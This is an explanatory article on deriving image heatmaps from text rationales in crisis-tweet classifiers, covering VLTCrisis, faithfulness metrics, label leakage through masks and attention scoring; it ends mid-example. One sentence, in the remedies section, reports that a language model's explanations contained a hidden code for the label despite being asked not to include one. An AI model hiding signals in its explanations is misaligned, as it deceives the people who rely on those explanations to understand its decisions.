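# Turning word-level explanations into image heatmaps in vision-language classifiers

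## Rationales, image patches and what makes an explanation good

A vision-language classifier takes a text and an image and assigns the pair one label from a fixed list. A common way to explain a text classifier is to point out the words that support its label. Researchers have extended this to images by scoring the chosen words against small squares of the picture and displaying the scores as a heatmap, brightest where the match is best. The method's appeal and its main weakness both follow from deriving the heatmap from the text when it is meant to explain the image's part in the decision.

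*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) illustrates the idea with a Twitter post. The post has a photo and the text "Hurricane Maria ripped the roofs off these homes in San Juan, Puerto Rico", and its label is "infrastructure damage".

The explanation starts from marked words, such as "ripped the roofs off these homes". These words are a rationale, a part of the input that someone offers as the evidence for the label. A grid divides the photo into equal squares, called patches, and the heatmap gives each patch a number between 0 and 1. A patch of clear sky should get a number near 0, and a patch of bare rafters a number near 1. This is called a transferred heatmap because the numbers come from the marked words, with no marks made on the photo.

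### Tokens, patches and embeddings

Nguyen and colleagues built VLTCrisis to produce such heatmaps. It runs on ViLT (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021), a model whose arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. ViLT takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it splits "giraffe" into "gi", "raf" and "fe". When a word is marked, VLTCrisis marks all of its tokens.

ViLT resizes the photo so that the shorter side is 384 pixels and the longer side at most 640, then cuts it into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A photo of 384 by 640 pixels gives the maximum of 12 × 20 = 240 patches, while a square photo gives 12 × 12 = 144. The patch size limits how fine a heatmap can be. A roof might fill a dozen patches, but a cracked wall and the undamaged window beside it can easily share one.

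ViLT turns every token and every patch into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. It looks up each token's embedding in a learned table and computes each patch's embedding by multiplying the patch's 3,072 raw colour values (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colour channels) by a learned matrix. To each embedding it then adds learned numbers for the item's position and for whether the item is text or image. The embeddings pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every embedding with a weighted mix of all the embeddings, and a small network processes the result.

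VLTCrisis compares the final embeddings. An alignment score measures how well one token matches one patch, and these scores form a score table with a row for each chosen token and a column for each patch. With six marked words of one token each and 240 patches, the table holds 1,440 scores, which some rule has to reduce to 240, one per patch.

### How far the words have already reached the patches

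What a high score means depends on whether text and image have mixed before the comparison.

A dual encoder processes text and images separately. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network for each, and their outputs are combined only in a final dot product. The embedding of a roof patch is therefore the same whatever the caption. *Distilled Dual-Encoder Model for Vision-Language Understanding* (2021) notes that this design is fast, but the shallow comparison is a weakness. When Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's outputs to judge whether a sentence fits a pair of images, it scored 50.99%, about the same as guessing.

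A single-stream encoder such as ViLT joins text tokens and image patches into one sequence and mixes them in every layer. By the last layer, the words have influenced the embedding of the roof patch. If "roofs" and that patch get a high matching score, part of that score may come from information the patch's embedding received from the word.

The architecture alone does not show how large that part is. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) covered a region of an image and asked five older models what object was there, with and without the caption. Hiding the whole caption worsened the predictions by only 1% to 10%, while hiding the whole image worsened predictions of covered words by up to 25%. The comparison is loose because the two figures use different error measures. These models also take regions from an object detector as input, whereas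 ViLT takes patches. Frank and colleagues suspect that noisy object labels in training gave the models little reason to use the text. Their result makes it plausible that words have a modest influence on patches, but they did not test ViLT.

Two other designs are easy to confuse with these. In *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, Bugliarello, Cotterell and colleagues (2020) describe "dual-stream" encoders, which process text and image in separate layers at first and then exchange information between them. A dual-stream encoder is not a dual encoder, because words do reach the image embeddings. Most recent multimodal language models place the image before the text and let each position draw only on earlier positions. In *Seeing is Understanding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the model's representation of the image is therefore the same whatever the question. When they let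 patches also draw on the question, scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 6.2% on average.

| Design | Example | Do words influence patches or regions? | Do patches or regions influence words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | CLIP | No | No |
| Single-stream encoder | ViLT | Yes, in every layer | Yes, in every layer |
| Dual-stream encoder | ViLBERT | Yes, after separate early layers | Yes, after separate early layers |
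| Language model with the image first | Molmo | No, if the words come later | Yes |

### Why transfer a rationale at all

Annotators could mark the image directly. Nguyen and colleagues decided against it because they consider marking visual rationales "costly and ill-defined".

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of text datasets with human-marked rationales, cite earlier findings that for some tasks annotators need little extra effort to mark the text that justifies a label. People also agree fairly well on which words to mark. Nguyen and colleagues' three annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

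The time needed to mark images depends a good deal on the tool. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators drew a box by clicking the four outermost points of an object, which took 7.4 seconds on average. An older method took a median of 42 seconds, with 25.5 spent on drawing and the rest on checks. At one box per image, Nguyen and colleagues' 6,126 training images would take roughly 13 hours at the faster rate and 71 at the slower. Real images may need several boxes, and annotators need training, but for a dataset of this size, time alone looks like a weak reason not to mark the images.

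The difficulty of defining the region seems more serious. A box suits a car or a dog, but Li, Caragea and colleagues (2018), in *Localizing and Quantifying Damage in Social Media Images*, stress that damage has no clear outline. They asked two people to mark the damage in ten photos and divided the area both had marked by the area either had marked. The average was 0.610, and on one photo it was 0.237. Ten photos is a small sample, but the disagreement is to be expected, because one person might mark only the hole in a roof while another includes the debris in the street. Li and colleagues thought a graded heatmap would fit damage better, but that only people with professional knowledge could draw one precisely, which would be very expensive.

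Transferring explanations from words to image patches avoids the question of where to draw the boundaries of relevant image regions, but it relies on the assumption that the image shows what the text says. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail on social media in general, but judge that it holds on average for posts about crises.

The method needs the assumption because the score table has rows only for the chosen words. If a photo of roofless homes has the text "Praying for everyone in San Juan tonight", the missing roofs may still decide the label, but no row of the table represents them. The heatmap will highlight the patches that best match "praying" or "San Juan" instead. This is a case of divergence, in which text and image carry different, unrelated or contradictory evidence for the label.

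### Plausibility and faithfulness

A heatmap that highlights the missing roofs will convince most people who look at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility and separate it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. The classifier might have predicted "infrastructure damage" from the words "Hurricane Maria" alone, because most training posts with those words had that label, and the heatmap could still look just as convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome in high-stakes settings, such as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the reasons shown with it are the ones the model used.

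Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make more accurate decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

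In real systems too, an explanation can agree better with people's judgements yet be a poorer guide to what the model used. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of ranking the words in film reviews by importance. Rankings from the model's attention weights scored 0.417 for agreement with the words people had marked. Rankings from LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the input and records how the output changes, scored 0.280, and random rankings scored 0.259. But removing the top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 when LIME had ranked them and by 0.129 when attention had, so LIME was better at identifying the words the model had used.

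Some systems try to guarantee faithfulness by giving the final classifier only the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues accept these systems as faithful by construction if the part that selects the rationale and the part that classifies are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg want them to face the same tests as any other system. Their caution seems right for images, because blurring a patch to "remove" it may leave some of its content visible.

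They also regard perfect faithfulness as out of reach, because any explanation simplifies the model and loses information. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a particular model and set of inputs. How to do this is still an open problem. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

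### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used proxies work by deletion. DeYoung and colleagues define two of them. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label when it sees the full input x. Let p(x \ r) be the probability it gives to the same label once the rationale r is gone, and p(r) the probability when only the rationale is left. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x \ r)

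sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

The hurricane post can illustrate comprehensiveness, using invented numbers. On the full post, the classifier gives "infrastructure damage" a probability of 0.90. Replacing the six marked words with asterisks and covering the patches that the heatmap ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.25. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. This is a high score, which is good because it means the classifier depended on what the rationale contained. If the probability had fallen only to 0.85, the classifier would have had plenty of other evidence that the rationale missed.

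Sufficiency is measured by putting the rationale back and hiding everything else. If the probability is now 0.84, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Despite the name, a smaller number is better. Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident when the rationale was hidden, which is a bad sign for the explanation. Negative sufficiency means that it was more confident with the rationale alone, perhaps because the rest of the post had been a distraction.

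Both formulas require a fixed set of items to delete, but a heatmap gives graded scores, so someone has to choose a cut-off. For text, DeYoung and colleagues delete as many tokens as people mark on average, or average the results over several cut-offs between 1% and 50%. The first method can't be used for images that nobody has marked. In one comparison, Nguyen and colleagues kept the top 25% of patches, which would be 60 out of 240.

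Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, apply both criteria to images as well as text and add a third, compactness. A compact rationale is small and made of connected pieces, so it does not include "good" from "not good" without the "not", or a single patch without its neighbours. Compactness mostly helps the reader, since a scattered rationale can be perfectly faithful.

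Nguyen and colleagues use the same subtractions but replace the probability for one post with performance over a whole test set:

comprehensiveness = performance(x) − performance(x \ r)

sufficiency = performance(x) − performance(r)

Their performance measure is Macro-F1, which scores predictions against the true labels and gives every class equal weight. This version is coarser than the probability formula, because Macro-F1 changes only when a predicted label changes. If deletion took the hurricane post from 0.90 to 0.55, the probability formula would give a drop of 0.35, but the performance formula would show no change because the label would stay the same. Macro-F1 also uses the true labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping out of any test of faithfulness, since an explanation has to be accurate about the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes.

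## Choosing the words and classifying from them

The choice of words limits what a transferred heatmap can show. Some selection methods are designed to find the words a person would point to, and others to find the words a classifier depends on.

### Where the words can come from

The most direct way to choose the words is to ask people. Nguyen and colleagues showed three annotators each post with its correct label and had them mark the words that explained the label. A majority vote settled disagreements. Human marks are easy to understand and can be used to check other methods. But new posts, such as those from the next hurricane, will arrive unmarked, and the words people mark may not be the ones the classifier relies on.

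A token classifier trained on marked examples can pick out the rationale in new posts by giving each token a probability of belonging to it. DeYoung and colleagues trained one model on the sum of the error in the label, the error in predicting the marked words, and penalties on the shape of the rationale. Because training rewards agreement with people, the chosen words tend to look sensible, but they are only predictions of what a person would mark.

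Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did without marked words. In their select-then-predict design, one network selects words and a second makes the prediction from the selected words alone. Both learn together by minimising:

prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training favours short and connected rationales. In a ten-word text, selecting words 4 to 6 gives three words and two switches, while selecting words 2, 5 and 9 gives three words and six switches, so a phrase receives a smaller penalty than scattered words. Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Of the words it selected to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared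 with 80.6% for a model that selected words by attention. The test is fairly lenient because it counts any word from the right sentence as correct.

Training the two networks together is difficult because selecting a word is a yes-or-no step, and the usual training methods need gradual changes. Jain, Pinter and colleagues avoid this problem in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) with a method called FRESH, which works in stages. They first train an ordinary classifier on the task and score how important each word is to its predictions. They then train a new classifier on the top-scoring words alone. Any scoring method can be used, including attention weights and LIME.

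LIME can also supply the words. Like other after-the-fact methods, it explains an existing classifier, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy or require marked words. Nguyen and colleagues used LIME with 1,000 altered samples to explain IncBERT, one of the models they compared with VLTCrisis. Brinner and Zarrieß instead adjust a mask step by step until the visible words give a high score for the label and the hidden words give a low one. Both methods feed the classifier texts with missing words, and Brinner and Zarrieß warn that neural networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data.

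The remaining option is to ask a language model for the words. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a post, a list of labels and one worked example, and asked it for a label and short phrases explaining that label. This takes no training and almost no marked data. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the phrases reflect how GPT-4 chose its label, let alone how a different classifier made its decision.

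A method like LIME seems the best starting point for explaining an existing classifier, because it at least measures that classifier's behaviour. VLTCrisis instead learns to choose the words people would mark, then classifies the post with everything else masked.

### How VLTCrisis gets from a post to a label

VLTCrisis contains two ViLT models. The first takes in the whole post and outputs an embedding for every token and patch. A GRU, a small network that processes the token embeddings in order and keeps a running memory, relates each token to its neighbours. A final sigmoid layer then outputs the probability that each token belongs to the rationale. A word made up of several tokens gets the highest of their probabilities.

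Most words in a post are usually not part of the rationale, so a network could do fairly well by marking almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues counter this with weights in the loss, the error that training reduces:

rationale loss = sum over all tokens j of (n / n_j) × BCE(y_j, p_j)

Here n is the number of tokens in the post and p_j is the predicted probability for token j. The label y_j is 1 if the annotators marked token j and 0 otherwise, and n_j is the number of tokens in the post with the same label as token j. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln(p_j) for a marked token and −ln(1 − p_j) for an unmarked one. It is close to zero when a prediction is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

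In a post with ten tokens, two of them marked, each marked token has a weight of 10/2 = 5 and each unmarked token has a weight of 10/8 = 1.25, so both groups have a total weight of 10. If the network gives every token a probability of 0.1, the unweighted loss is 2 × 2.303 + 8 × 0.105 = 5.45, which is lower than the 6.93 from giving every token 0.5. With the weights, the losses are 24.08 and 13.86, so marking almost nothing is now the worse strategy.

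The same network also learns to predict the post's label, because earlier studies had found that learning both tasks together improves the rationales:

total loss = label loss + 0.09 × rationale loss

Nguyen and colleagues tuned the weight of 0.09 on separate posts. The rationale loss is a sum over all the tokens, so it can make up a sizable part of the total even at this small weight. In the ten-token post, predicting 0.5 everywhere adds 0.09 × 13.86 = 1.25 to the total, while giving the five labels equal probability adds 1.61.

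VLTCrisis then builds the heatmap from the chosen words. An optimal-transport calculation scores how well each image patch aligns with each chosen token, and each patch keeps its highest score. VLTCrisis replaces all the other words with asterisks and blurs the patches with low scores. For example, in the post "#StormAlert9 possible tornado in Winter Park? Tree uprooted and whole wall collapsed. Weird", only "Tree uprooted and whole wall collapsed" remains. The second ViLT learns to classify these masked posts, and its output is the final label.

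### Accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues scored the labels with Macro-F1 and the rationales with Token-F1, which combines the share of tokens the model chose that annotators had also marked and the share of marked tokens that the model chose.

| Model | Input | Macro-F1 (labels) | Token-F1 (rationales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Text and image | 0.834 | Gives no rationales |
| VLTCrisis | Text and image | 0.822 | 0.826 |
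| IncBERT, explained with LIME | Text and image | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| GPT-4 with one example | Text and image | 0.673 | 0.552 |
| RACLC | Text | 0.640 | 0.811 |

The order of the top three models is less certain than it looks. Only nine of the 955 test posts belong to the class "affected individuals", but the class makes up a fifth of Macro-F1 because it is one of five. A model that found five of the nine posts with no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.71 for the class, and finding a sixth would raise it to 0.80. That one post would raise Macro-F1 by 0.017, which is more than the gap between VLTCrisis and the fine-tuned CLIP model and nearly as much as the gap to IncBERT. The lead over the best text-only model (0.660) and the best image-only model (0.630) is much more certain.

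The training set has only 70 texts in this class, and Nguyen and colleagues cite the lack of data as a main cause of errors. VLTCrisis scored 0.00 for the class on all three hurricanes in the dataset, but its Token-F1 for the class was 1.00 on Hurricane Irma and 0.96 on Hurricane Harvey. These figures come from only a few posts, but they show that a model can pick out the annotators' words almost perfectly and still get the labels wrong.

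Token-F1 also favours VLTCrisis, which was trained on marks from the same annotators who supplied the reference answers. LIME had no access to those marks. Its lower score means it agrees less with people, but does not measure how well it identifies the words IncBERT used. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to current language models.

The comparison with CLIP also does not show how much masking reduces accuracy, because CLIP is a different architecture from ViLT. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, report that select-then-predict models commonly make more errors than the same architecture does on the full text. The right comparison would be with a single ViLT trained on unmasked posts, which Nguyen and colleagues' accuracy table does not include.

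### Can the mask give away the label?

Nguyen and colleagues call VLTCrisis "interpretable by design" because its final prediction depends only on the extracted rationales. Jain and colleagues defend FRESH in the same way. They consider the selected words a faithful explanation because the classifier received no other text, even if the classifier is complex and the scores that picked the words are unreliable. The claim still appears in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), which describes Lei and colleagues' design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

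A word that the first network hides can still affect the outcome by changing which other words stay visible. The argument is correct about what the second network receives, but the first network receives the whole post, and in VLTCrisis it also learned to predict the label.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One model classifies a film review from the full text. A selector then keeps the first word of the review if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. A second model that receives only these words can reproduce every verdict by counting them, so it can be as accurate as the first model even though the words don't explain the verdicts.

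Ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector and a classifier trained together on images of handwritten digits, where the classifier saw only one pixel per image, chosen by the selector. The classifier was right 96.0% of the time, against 97.8% for a model that saw all 784 pixels. The selector was recognising the digit and passing on the answer through the position of the pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked this with EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images with randomly hidden pixels, so it could not have learned the code. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Masking words in a short post could easily carry a code like this, since ten words can be masked in 1,024 ways and there are only five labels to pass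 on.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, worked out exactly when a selection is free of such leaks. The probability of making it must depend only on what stays visible:

p(selection | visible values) = p(selection | visible values, hidden values, label)

For a post, this means that changing a hidden word must never change which words are chosen, and a single counterexample proves a leak. VLTCrisis does not enforce this condition, because every token's embedding depends on the whole post.

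In practice, two features of VLTCrisis make it unlikely that the first network leaks the class through a crude code, such as choosing one word for damage and two for rescue. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the training, the first network gets no feedback from the second, so it is not rewarded for passing on a signal. The rationale loss also pulls its choices towards the words people marked, which leaves little room for arbitrary patterns.

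A subtler leak is harder to dismiss. The human marks also depend on the label, because the annotators knew it before they marked anything. One post labeled "affected individuals" reads "Cyclone Mora: 4 killed in Manipur, 140 houses destroyed in Mizoram". The natural words to mark are "4 killed", but if the label were "infrastructure damage", they would be "140 houses destroyed". To imitate the annotators well, a network must in effect pick the label before it picks the phrase. The second ViLT then receives "4 killed" without the competing evidence and can hardly predict a different label.

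Jacovi and Goldberg call this problem a dominant selector. They imagine a selector trained on words that people marked as reasons, as in VLTCrisis. It is given a film review that mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed by the film's length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but people avoid marking such a word as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the classifier instead. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but nobody could guess this from the explanation.

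The class "not humanitarian" may have an even simpler leak. It makes up 504 of the 955 test posts, and Nguyen and colleagues show example rationales only for the other four classes. It is hard to pick words that explain why a post is not about damage, victims or aid. If the first network chooses none, the text becomes a row of asterisks. The alignment scores start at zero, so the whole photo would be blurred too. The second ViLT could then learn that an empty post means "not humanitarian".

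One could test for all of this by training a classifier only on the positions of the asterisks and the strength of the blur. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test, but Jacovi and Goldberg ran one on text models. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, a classifier that saw only the mask reached 41.4% for Lei and colleagues' design and 35.4% for FRESH. FRESH trains its parts separately, so separate training may have reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. The test shows that the mask contains information about the label, but not that the model's own classifier uses it.

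### Proposed remedies

Jethani and colleagues' solution, REAL-X, trains the classifier on random masks. These carry no information about the label, so the classifier has no code to learn, and the selector has to find features that are useful to this classifier. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and accuracy was still 86.7% when measured with EVAL-X. The same change would be easy to try on the second ViLT and should help with empty posts and patterns of asterisks.

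It would not help with the cyclone post, because "4 killed" points to "affected individuals" for any competent classifier. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this weakness on film reviews. Its explanations are words associated with the label a model has already predicted, chosen using nothing else from the model. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, so the check did not flag them. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli and colleagues (2024) proved that EVAL-X and two other common scores do not reliably rank explanations without a hidden code above those with one. They developed a score that does, STRIPE-X, and used it to find that a language model's explanations contained a code for the label even when the prompt asked for explanations without one.

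Other remedies change what replaces the masked words. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, point out that a fixed replacement value makes the mask easy to read. VLTCrisis uses such a value, an asterisk. They instead use random draws from the data, which a classifier could spot only if it had learned which values normally occur together. This worked in their experiments, but they did not test it on posts. A pretrained model such as ViLT has already learned a good deal about which words go together, so random words in a sentence would stand out. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) suggests drawing the replacements from a generative model, which should make them fit the visible words better.

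Oosterhuis and colleagues' method is the only one of these with a proof that it cannot leak. It starts with everything hidden, reveals a few features at a time, bases each choice only on what it has already revealed, and never hides a revealed feature again. For a post, it would have to choose the first word by position alone, before reading any of the text. This is a serious drawback for a short text, where the important phrase could be anywhere.

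Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. Their predict-select-verify procedure classifies the full input first, then looks for words that support the decision, and finally checks that the same classifier gives the same label from those words alone. The resulting rationale is enough evidence for the decision, but not necessarily everything the classifier used.

Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction, and they object that a classifier may respond arbitrarily to texts with missing words. They argue that the selector itself must be understandable, and they found that current selectors are not. When they replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms that left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. For the first model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the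 replaced one. Graduate students with machine learning knowledge tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

The more modest claim of predict-select-verify seems to fit VLTCrisis better. The design guarantees that the final classifier received only the masked post, but not that the visible words are the reason for the label, because the first network may have determined the label when it chose them.

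### Words that name nothing visible

A rationale free of leaks could still be a poor starting point for a heatmap if its words don't describe anything visible. "4 killed" is an excellent reason for the label "affected individuals", but no image patch can show how many people died in Manipur, and few news photos show the dead at all. In their GPT-4 prompt, Nguyen and colleagues use a post about relief for Hurricane Harvey victims, with "$20 million fund" as part of the example answer. The phrase supports the label "rescue effort" but doesn't describe anything a photo could show. "Ripped the roofs off" works well as an example because it is a good reason for its label and also describes a visible event.

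The problem lies in selecting the words as much as in matching them to the image. The annotators marked words that explained the label, and the rationale loss rewards the network for finding the same words. Neither the annotation nor the loss depends on whether a photo could show what the words describe. Raising Token-F1 would not help, because a network with a perfect score would choose "4 killed" every time.

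In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Ma and Peng (2024) had GPT-4 list the visible parts and features that identify each of 1,000 kinds of object, such as the breast, beak and tail of an American robin. Four people rated samples from the list for whether the features were visually distinct, and the average was 4.54 out of 5. Words like these name things a heatmap can highlight, but they describe a kind of object in general, not what a particular post says, so they cannot serve as the text half of the explanation. Damage also varies more in appearance than robins do. A list for "infrastructure damage" might include missing roofs, cracked walls and debris but still miss a flooded substation.

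A compromise would be to keep the full rationale for the text and use only the words that describe something visible for the image. This would keep "140 houses destroyed", perhaps without the number, and drop "$20 million fund". A post whose only evidence is "4 killed" would have no words left and so no heatmap, which seems better than highlighting whichever patch best matches "killed".

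## Scoring words against patches by similarity or attention

Every chosen word needs an alignment score with every patch, where a higher score means a closer match. The table below shows scores for two words and four patches of an imagined photo of a damaged street.

| | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roofs" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "killed" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

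"Roofs" has two good matches and two poor ones. "Killed" has no good match. Its best score is 0.2, on the street, and its other scores are nearly as high. A heatmap made from this table should be bright on the roof for "roofs" and dark everywhere for "killed".

The scores between words and patches usually come from embedding similarity, attention weights or gradients. VLTCrisis uses optimal transport, which starts from pairwise similarities and then matches all the words to all the patches at once.

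### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For a token embedding t and a patch embedding v:

score(t, v) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

Here t · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a score of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

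Scoring a word against a patch by similarity only makes sense if the model represents both in a common space. CLIP has such a space, but learned it by matching whole images with whole texts. Its image encoder summarizes the image in an extra token added to the patches, and its text encoder summarizes the text in the end-of-text token. CLIP's matching score is the cosine similarity of these two summary embeddings, so individual words and patches affect it only through the summaries.

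*What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) compares individual words and patches directly. Its method, TCLIP, takes the final-layer outputs for all tokens and patches and applies the projections that CLIP uses for its text and image summaries. One matrix multiplication then gives a score for every token-patch pair. This assumes that projections trained on summaries also suit individual words and patches. A word's embedding also includes information from earlier words, because CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In "Hurricane Maria ripped the roofs off", the embedding of "roofs" may include information about the hurricane.

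ViLT needs no extra projection, since its tokens and patches mix in every layer, although that mixing can itself raise a score.

The choice of layer matters too. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) gave CLIP's image encoder photos of objects and pictures of the objects' printed names. At each layer, they trained a classifier on one kind of picture and tested it on the other. Recognition of objects within photos rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the layers, and recognition of printed words from about 60%. Transfer from one kind of picture to the other rose noticeably only after 90%. These results favour the last layers for comparing words with images, but only indirectly, because the words went through the image encoder rather than the text encoder.

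A single patch may also show too little to match any word. For example, a patch of bare rafters could be mistaken for part of a fence. Xiao, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cognitive and Aesthetic Causality for Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, align words with patches to classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. They add written descriptions of whole objects because small patches often lack the coherent meaning of a complete region.

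### Weights that must sum to one

Many methods turn each row of scores into weights with a softmax:

weight of patch j = exp(s_j / τ) / sum over all patches k of exp(s_k / τ)

The score of patch j is s_j. The temperature τ sets how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences, and a low value exaggerates them more. At a temperature of 0.1, the example table becomes:

| | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
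|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roofs" | 0.88 | 0.12 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| "killed" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

"Killed" now has a clear peak of 0.43 on the street, although its similarity there is only 0.2. The softmax weights must add up to one, so even when a word matches nothing, the most similar patch gets the most weight, however weak the match. At a temperature of 1, the peak for "killed" shrinks to 0.27, so its prominence comes largely from the chosen temperature.

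A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 would produce the same weights as the row for "killed", even though they would mean that the word matches every patch well. A reader therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether a word matched all of the patches or none of them.

Rescaling a map for display can cause the same problem without a softmax. A common rule subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides by the range. The scores for "killed" then become 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, so the street is as bright for "killed" as the rafters are for "roofs". The method in *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) ends with this rule. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) colours patches warm if their response is above the image's average and cool if it is below, so practically any picture will have some warm patches.

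A fixed cut-off on the raw scores would avoid this. With a cut-off of 0.3, "roofs" would keep two patches and "killed" none. But a cosine similarity of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for different words and photos, so one cut-off may not work for all of them.

### Attention from words to patches

Attention weights come from a softmax inside the model. A transformer layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Each head computes three lists of numbers for every token and patch: a query, a key and a value. The attention from word i to patch j is:

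A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i is the word's query, k_j is the patch's key and d is the number of entries in each. The head then adds up the values of all the items, weighted by A_ij, and uses the result to update the word's embedding. A_ij is therefore the patch's share of the total weight in that sum.

Scoring by attention requires a model in which words attend to patches, as they do in ViLT. CLIP has no attention between words and patches. The summary token in its image encoder attends to the patches, but that attention is the same for every caption. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither raw attention nor rollout, which combines the attention of successive layers, explains CLIP's match between an image and a particular text.

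In ViLT, the softmax covers text tokens as well as patches, so most of the attention weight for "killed" can fall on other words and very little on the photo. Rescaling the patch weights to add up to one removes this useful information.

Some of the attention weight goes to positions with no relevant content, called attention sinks. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, measured one in CLIP's text encoder, using requests to segment an object in a photo. In the final layer, the end token gave 0.68 of its attention to the token that marks the start of every text and 0.14 to the words describing the object. Wahba and colleagues cite similar sinks among the image patches of vision-language models. A heatmap of raw attention can therefore have a bright spot where nothing relevant is visible.

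Scoring by attention also requires choosing which heads to use. ViLT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so each word has 144 possible maps. LLaVA-1.5, a model that generates text about images, has 1,024 heads. Averaging all the heads mixes those that locate objects with those that do something else, while using only the last layer can miss matches made in earlier layers.

Even with the right head, a patch with a large attention weight may have little effect, either because its value contributes little or because later layers don't use it. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are good explanations, and Wahba and colleagues cite studies on both sides.

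### Weighting attention by its effect

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some quantity inside the model changed slightly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine gradients with attention. For each layer they compute:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, gradient × attention)

The gradient is that of the chosen output with respect to each attention weight. It can be the score for a label, such as "infrastructure damage". Suppose that a word attends to two patches through two heads, with these invented numbers:

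| | Attention to rafters | Gradient | Attention to sky | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

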